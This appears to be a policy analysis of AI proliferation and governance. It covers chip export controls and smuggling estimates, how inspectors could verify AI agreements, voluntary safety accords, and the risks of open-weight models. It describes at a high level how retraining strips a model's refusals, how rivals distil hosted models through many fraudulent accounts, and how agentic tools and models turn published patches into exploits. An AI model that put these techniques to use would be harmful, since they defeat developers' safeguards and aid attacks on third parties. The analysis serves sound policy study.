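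Until November 2026, the controls also had a large legal gap. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. BIS held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. According to BIS (2026), the new rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

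Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. That measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings.

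At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is slow enough to keep a customer well behind the frontier. But if software gains cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, then a year later the same chips could match the result in under six weeks. The threshold would then have to fall tenfold a year just to block the same capability.

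The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia responded quickly by telling its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related data centres on hold. It also identifies a remaining gap: Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

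### How many chips got through

Nobody has a complete count of smuggled chips, so analysts work from court cases, press investigations and trade statistics. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

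Epoch AI's researchers reached their estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Then they estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and how much each one sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is reassuring, although some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

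A few cases dominate the allegations. The table gives Epoch AI's figures and the status of each case as Grunewald and Epoch AI describe it.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, American server maker | About 80,000 | 141,000 | Prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 | The company denies smuggling |
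| Aperia, Singaporean cloud company | About 10,000 | 10,000 | The chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | A plea deal indicates the chips reached China |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the alleged total, and the Megaspeed evidence is disputed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. If all of Megaspeed's chips are where they should be, the total of public allegations falls by almost two fifths. The US government was not persuaded, and it put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its export blacklist in November 2026 (Shilov 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

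The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. At 80%, the true total would be a quarter more than the detected amount, and at 10% it would be ten times as much. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. But Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

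Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records never match exactly, and some of these servers may have held ordinary processors, but $3 billion is a large gap. Nanos and colleagues put the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At the world average for computing power per watt in early 2026, that would be around two million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range. Their figure rests partly on private data and probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

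Grunewald estimates that smuggling and renting together supply almost half of China's AI compute. His examples suggest that sellers could have caught some of this trade by asking what buyers wanted the chips for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

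A leak of 3% would be a disaster for nuclear safeguards, since 3% of the material under IAEA inspection is about 6,000 significant quantities. How much a leak of chips matters depends on the aim. The United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China in total computing power, so the chips China was unable to buy may matter more than the ones it smuggled. If the aim were to keep certain actors from gaining a fixed capability, 660,000 chips would be far more than any of them needed.

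### What the controls did to the number of developers

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. None of these models had been released when the first chip controls took effect in October 2022. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models met this threshold, so the number of developers may have been higher.

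The controls could not have stopped most of this growth, because they did not apply to American companies. They did limit how much compute the Chinese developers had. Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's import data, which include the chips China makes for itself. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Without the controls, China would presumably have bought many more foreign chips, though it limited imports itself in 2025.

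The current number of frontier developers depends on how the term is defined. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all American, as the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Its definition also includes developers with fewer chips but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Adding the six firms that Epoch AI elsewhere treats as China's leaders gives eleven, about the same number as in mid-2025 by the cruder test of 10^25 operations.

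So the controls seem to have affected how much Chinese developers can do more than whether they exist. This still matters for risk because, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose capability everyone knows can take more precautions when the runner-up is further behind. But the five best-equipped developers are in one country and compete with each other, and the controls don't widen the gaps between them.

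Far fewer companies own AI chips than use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. An authority could therefore learn a good deal about many developers from the records of a few chip owners.

Large sites are more numerous. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of global AI compute. When the project began, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it covered 13 large American sites holding about 15%. The average covered site's share has therefore fallen from 1.2% to 0.5%. A separate database listed more than 500 clusters of AI chips in September 2026. A monitor who starts with the biggest sites can expect each further percentage point of global compute to take more effort to cover than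 the last.

### How inspectors would check an AI agreement

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) sketches a possible agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for supervised access if something did not match. Each side would get warning of what the other was doing, but neither would have to stop at any level of capability. Daley considers this a weaker bargain but an easier one to reach.

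Such an agreement would need several kinds of checking, and each gets harder in its own way.

| Check | As chips multiply | As sites multiply | As developers multiply | When a capability needs less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | More entries and larger samples | More places to visit | Little change if they rent from the same owners | Smaller losses matter, so samples grow again |
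| Location checks | More false alarms, though checking is mostly automatic | More reference servers | Little change | Older chips without the feature become useful |
| Data-centre inspection | More records to compare | More visits | More customers to identify and more secrets to protect | The threshold has to fall, which brings in smaller sites |
| Search for hidden sites | More chips that could go missing | More buildings to rule out | More suspects | Sites become too small to notice |

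A chip register would require manufacturers to report the serial number of every advanced chip they sold and owners to report every transfer. Inspectors would visit to check that the chips were there. Serial numbers alone are not enough, because they can be copied. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House of Representatives cites a 2024 investigation into smugglers who, when warned of an inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Each chip would need a built-in identity that inspectors could verify and nobody could copy.

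The sampling rule for nuclear stores gives an idea of how inspectors' work would grow. For a 90% chance of noticing a loss, they would have to check about 2.3 times the total number of chips divided by the number a cheat would need to take. With 15 million H100-equivalents in the world and a cheat who needed 15,000, they would check about 2,300. World compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute needed for the forbidden capability also fell tenfold over a year, inspectors would then have to check about 58,000 chips, 25 times as many.

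The same calculation gives the opposite result for frontier training. Spending on the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, and because chips also get cheaper, compute rises roughly fivefold. A cheat trying to keep up with the frontier would have to divert about 78,000 H100-equivalents the following year, and inspectors could detect the diversion by checking about 1,100. An agreement about the strongest models might therefore get easier to check every year, while one about a fixed capability would quickly get harder to check.

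A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Computers can do this millions of times a day at little cost. But if faults and repairs kept one chip in a thousand from replying on a given day, 15 million chips would produce 15,000 false alarms. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia would have passed while Alibaba was renting it.

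Data centre inspectors need to find out what the chips have been used for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers mechanisms built into the chips that could confirm compliance without revealing the developer's data or methods. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. This assumes that the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres and that developers can't evade them by using ordinary consumer chips. Neither assumption would hold if a dangerous model needed only a few hundred chips.

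Identifying the customer is as important as identifying the chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot learn how China uses compute unless cloud companies must identify their customers. Each additional developer adds to this work, because each has its own secrets and may have its own shell companies.

Large data centres are hard to hide for long. Analysts at Epoch AI find them through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. TechSpot explains that AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment sits around the building or on the roof, where analysts can count the fans and estimate the power supply. But most of the companies that build these sites are not trying to hide them, and a government could put one underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power.

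This method works because the sites are large. The smallest sites Epoch AI tracks draw somewhat less than 50 megawatts and the largest over 1,000, whereas 760 H100s need about one megawatt, no more than many ordinary industrial buildings. Inspectors looking for a site that small would depend on informers and purchase records, as they did with hidden nuclear plants. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, so the biggest training runs may stay easy to detect even as smaller ones become hard to find.

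### How much certainty to demand

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would have to let the other inspect some suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than technical calculations. They reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it would tolerate, since inspectors also see things they did not come for. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty Kennedy announced that summer did not ban underground tests.

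Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three inspections a year would have a 15% chance of picking the right one, and seven a 35% chance. If a government carried out one secret test a year for five years, three annual inspections would have a 56% chance of catching at least one, and seven an 88% chance. Even a 56% risk of exposure might have deterred a cautious government. Instead, both countries went on testing underground legally, without inspections.

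Panda and James McKeon similarly conclude in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. They recommend avoiding worst-case thinking, but this is hard for any government that fears a rival is about to build superintelligence. They also complain that people working on AI confuse the IAEA's work inside individual countries with arms-control inspection, which checks that rivals are keeping an agreement with each other. A chip register resembles the IAEA's work. Daley's agreement on training runs is closer to arms control, and either party could withdraw if the other seemed to gain.

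The nuclear record gives some support for starting with an imperfect inspection system. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for nonproliferation, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. Each followed a weaker system, and the weaker nonproliferation system repeatedly missed secret plants. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI now, with powers that governments can quickly extend after a scare. The evidence is limited, since Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include a failure nobody noticed.

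Daley is less hopeful. Inspectors need more access to provide more assurance, and that access exposes more secrets. Better AI tools help inspectors spot violations but also let them infer things they were not supposed to learn. If the parties restrict access to prevent this, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand still more assurance. He thinks solving one of these problems can make another worse.

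The case for tolerating doubt also carries over only partly from test bans. One missed underground test would rarely have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of weapons, but a missed training run might matter far more if it gave a lasting lead, and nobody can undo it once copies of the weights exist. Daley himself says that a country expecting such a lead would have no reason to join. A 56% chance of detection after five years would be useless against a project that takes months. The sensible standard is probably a good chance of catching a large run before it ends, with much less concern about small runs that inspectors would probably miss.

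### Six companies, sixteen signatories and the United Nations

Three recent attempts at agreement differ greatly in size, and the smallest has the most definite terms.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

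The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

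António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made the broadest proposal. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). There is no text yet, so the terms could still turn out firm or weak.

The pattern is consistent with the odds of getting every party to agree. If each party independently had a 95% chance of accepting a demanding text, the chance that all would accept it would be 74% for six parties, 44% for sixteen, and about 1 in 20,000 for all 193 UN members. Drafters who want many signatures usually have to ask for less or accept that some parties will stay out.

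But the difference probably has more to do with which governments the parties answer to than with how many parties there are. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, and they accepted dates when the White House asked for them. The accord's signatories are all American companies, and they were negotiating with a government that can regulate them. The Paris signatories answer to several governments, and the most powerful one was absent. Six companies from six countries might have produced a text much closer to the Paris one.

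The accord also sets its deadlines more firmly than its requirements. Companies join voluntarily and hire their own auditors. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards, and neither had passed by early December. Like OpenAI's 2023 proposal, the accord does not limit who may build powerful AI or how much compute they may use.

Its membership is more impressive than its terms. The six companies are the five developers with the most compute and the largest seller of chips, whereas the Paris Call lacks two of those five developers. Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend a "cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Members would make military AI systems recognisable, for instance with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because outsiders could lose access to valuable government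 markets.

A small group can work only if it includes those who matter, and the accord has no Chinese member. According to Epoch AI's import figures, the United States and China have together received about 82% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger from frontier training. Malaysia, Thailand and other host countries would still have to cooperate, as Daley notes, or the chips would move there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also relied heavily on two superpowers, but many of the countries that joined them had little desire for a bomb. Few countries have so little interest in AI, so Guterres has a harder task than the treaty's sponsors had.

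## Open-weight models: what happens when anyone can hold a copy

The agreements that governments and companies have tried so far cover those who train powerful models, but not the people who can use a model once its developer has published the weights. By publishing them, one company can increase the number of holders from one to an unknown number.

Published weights are a finished product that the developer cannot recall. The Decoder quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, on the "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking ability of open models. Nuclear history has no close parallel. Khan's network offered centrifuges and designs to four governments over more than fifteen years, but each customer still had to enrich its own uranium. When *The Progressive* published the workings of the hydrogen bomb, its readers lacked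 the materials to build one.

Retraining can also remove a published model's refusals. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost for one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute. Only one person has to pay this, because that person can publish the altered copy.

### From downloading a model to doing harm with it

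Far more people can download a model than can run it. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Someone with a fast home connection of one gigabit a second could download them in about three hours. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 chips just to hold the weights, and somewhat more to run the model. Few people own that many, but three rented servers with eight chips each would probably be enough. Those 24 chips are about 3% of the number that triggers the American licensing rule on remote access, so chip controls designed to limit training would hardly restrict renting them.

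An attacker needs much less hardware than a business serving millions of customers. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Scientific American reports.

Skill and intent narrow the group further. Suppose a million people could download a model, 1% of them can run it, 10% of those know enough to attack somebody with it, and 0.1% of those want to. That leaves one person. If cloud companies host the model for anyone who pays, users no longer need their own hardware and the figure rises to a hundred. If the model also supplies the missing skill, it rises to a thousand. The example is simplified, since criminals will buy the hardware they need, and a cloud company can refuse customers or keep records. But the number of downloads is still a poor measure of danger, because the number of dangerous users can grow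 even when downloads don't.

### Moonshot's attempt to trim a model's hacking skills

Even if nobody can limit who holds a model, its developer can try to make each copy less dangerous. Moonshot AI tried this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it put on its own servers in late October 2026 and published on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text practises tasks and learns from its successes.

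Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as Moonshot scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the ability to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding work. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the other models.

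| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot therefore lowered the risk from each holder by much less than its extra training had raised it. If test scores translated directly into successful attacks, a 12% increase in attempts would cancel the benefit, and publishing the weights probably increases the number of potential attackers by far more than that.

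Still, this experiment is useful because developers rarely publish a comparison with and without a safeguard. Removing data is also harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill rather than just strip out the refusals. But hacking overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming that the model learned most of it anyway. Knowledge of particular pathogens might be easier to leave out, since few customers need it.

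Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard sets no fixed limit on capability, so as closed models improve, it allows open ones to become as dangerous as the closed ones were a few months before. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that anyone can run in private and one that a company hosts behind filters and identity checks.

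K3.1 Pro may have added little to what an attacker could do, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher on Moonshot's test. Each developer in turn can make a similar argument. But if each compares its release with the last one, the capability of openly available models can keep rising without any single release seeming to matter much.

Independent tests suggest that the trimmed model is still good at hacking. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges, and that neither completed the hardest one. AISI treats Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as the closed frontier of that month. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach this level. That fits Moonshot's claim to be some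 months behind. It also means that after about five months, anyone could get a frontier hacking capability without a company's protections.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models matters because it is roughly the length of Toner's adaptation buffer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index of ability to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public.

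| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had grown only because 29 days had passed without a better open release. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

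Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the shortest estimates understate the lag.

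All these figures measure time from a closed model's public release. Companies may have had equally capable models in private for some time before that, which gives them and any government they warn longer to prepare. A hospital that learns of the capability on release day gets no extra time.

The lag can also vary by skill. The House committee cites a September 2026 finding by an American developer that the newest open model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Withholding it seems to have delayed wider access to this skill by about five months.

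### What attackers have done so far

In September 2026 there was still little sign of a wave of attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since an intelligence warning in June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected a wave of attacks, because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

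Two months later the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September. The agency attributes the rise to attack software that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security firms developed such tools to test their clients' defences. Combined with a cheap model, they work faster than a human attacker, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

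The NCSC also gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. Their tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This is good evidence that attacks have increased and weaker evidence that open weights caused the increase. The agency gave no count, and it named two sources of cheap AI, open models and illegally resold access to hosted ones, without estimating the share of each. Some attackers would presumably have switched to the resellers if no open model had existed. As its main example, the House committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions within days that autumn used a Chinese attack tool with a DeepSeek model. But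 DeepSeek's models are also available through hosted services, so the attackers may not have downloaded it.

The NCSC's point about good practice is reassuring only for organisations that follow it. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated. A waterworks with poor security that was safe because nobody looked for its weaknesses may no longer be safe. In the risk formula, AI has so far raised the number of attempts and perhaps the chance that each succeeds, but it has not clearly raised the harm from each success.

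Installing updates promptly does not always protect users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Because users could not yet install those fixes, the earlier argument that frequent updates protect browsers is a little weaker than it looked, although developers could shorten the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it.

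None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe. Under the test Hendrycks and colleagues propose, harm that stays local does not justify limiting the number of holders. The more serious worry is that a developer will publish a model with a capability whose harm spreads, such as making a contagious germ, and that nobody will be able to undo the release.

### Copying a model through its answers

Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, but a rival can also copy much of the model's ability without them, by distillation. The rival sends the hosted model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This usually breaks the terms of service. It also defeats part of the purpose of hosted access, because customers whom the developer can monitor and refuse are still able to copy the model's ability.

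This kind of copying is hard to spot if the copier spreads its questions over many accounts. Anthropic has complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Forkast. If the copier used each one to ask only a hundred questions a day, which is not unusual for a programmer, it would collect 2.4 million answers a day.

American officials think distillation explains much of China's progress. In summer 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. In November the House committee reported that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. It concluded that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers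 train on.

Moonshot had already denied copying existing models to build K3, and attributed the model's gains to its own architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports this reply and adds that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. 佘 takes this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on copying.

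Neither side has proved its case. A new architecture doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can use both. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so it would keep whatever K3 had gained from Fable's answers. But showing that a company collected answers is much easier than showing how much of its progress came from them, and part of the committee's evidence is classified. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results on software exploits support the accusation, presumably because a copied model does worst at what its source refused to demonstrate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 and gave it 32% for building exploits, which supports the premise that it was weak, although CAISI still ranked it above the previous best open model. K3.1 Pro made up much of that shortfall within months, which is hard to explain by copying alone if Moonshot's account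 of its training is right.

If distillation accounts for most of the progress, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their hosted models better. Better guarding will protect their revenue but do little to slow the spread if distillation accounts for only a small part.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Before a model is published, a government can target the chips its developer trains on, the hosted models the developer might distil, and the decision to publish. After publication, it can make it harder for large users to get the chips to run the model, but it can't do much about someone who rents 24 chips.

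On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either of two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for every customer in the world. No government could shut off K3.1 Pro this way, because anyone can hold a copy of its weights.

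The US government also cannot require a company in Beijing to get a license before publishing a model. It could try to stop American developers from publishing, but by Raschka's figures the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Removing Ergo would not have changed the most capable model that an attacker could download. The most permissive of the capable developers determines what the world can download, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

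The House committee mostly accepts this. Its recommendations include finding out which Chinese models American organisations are running, sharing information about threats, and penalising illicit distillation. The committee also wants an American alternative, having found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. It therefore objects mainly to who supplies the open models that American businesses use. An American alternative might reduce dependence on China, but it would also mean one more developer giving away powerful models.

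China's position is also mixed. The committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and it interprets this as a plan to make foreign customers dependent on Chinese technology before the terms get stricter. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Yet in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. It has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government worried about attacks on its own infrastructure has much the same reasons as Washington to keep such tools from spreading.

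Commercial motives may matter as much as state policy. A company that can't get enough chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let others host the model, as happened with K3. American chip controls may therefore have given Chinese developers one more reason to publish, although Meta published Llama without such a shortage.

### The case for publishing weights

AISI, whose tests provide some of the best evidence of danger, also lists benefits of open models: private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of AI safety research. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's inner workings. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it during a study.

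Open models also put downward pressure on prices. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, there are only four substantial providers of closed models, and the savings are large once an open model can do a given task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only model ahead of it on a widely used index. Opponents of openness often have a stake in this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Ball may be right, but OpenAI sells access to closed models, which is a reason to want his argument spelled out.

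On security, Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody usually examines. A bank or a power company can do this without sending its code to an outside firm. This argument is good where defenders have the staff to repair what they find. Chismon's warning suggests that many lack the staff, or can't yet trust an AI system to act on their networks, in which case publication helps attackers before it helps defenders. Lawfare interprets a recent call to action by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that nobody can now confine AI's offensive abilities to benign users. If that is right, withholding open models from defenders would only make things worse.

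The June shutdown is the strongest argument for openness outside the United States. Hospitals, companies and ministries in allied countries that relied on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 lost them overnight because of an order they had no say in. A country with its own copy of an open model and the chips to run it can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. No one can take the copy away, which is also why no one can take a dangerous copy away from an attacker. The country still depends on somebody else for the next version, and it may not be able to tell what the developer trained the model to do.

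These benefits come mostly from general abilities, such as coding, translation and analysis, while the most serious risks come from a few specialised ones. A developer could in principle publish a model that has the general abilities without the dangerous ones. K3.1 Pro shows that this is hard for hacking, where the harmful skill develops from the useful one. It may be more feasible for pathogens. A developer could test this as Moonshot did, by training the model with and without the dangerous material and publishing both scores before releasing the weights.

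## Restricted access to the strongest models, and the danger of too few holders

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish can keep the weights private and choose who uses it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The restriction gave people who defend important software a head start of some months, but it also let one company decide which of them got it.

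### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic judged that its model Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and attributed this skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

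Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would use them carelessly. On 7 April it said it did not plan a general release of the model. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

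Access widened in steps, with one interruption. The table draws on four Anthropic sources: the April announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations got Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, became eligible if they met security requirements |
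| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards; Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, after an order from the US government |
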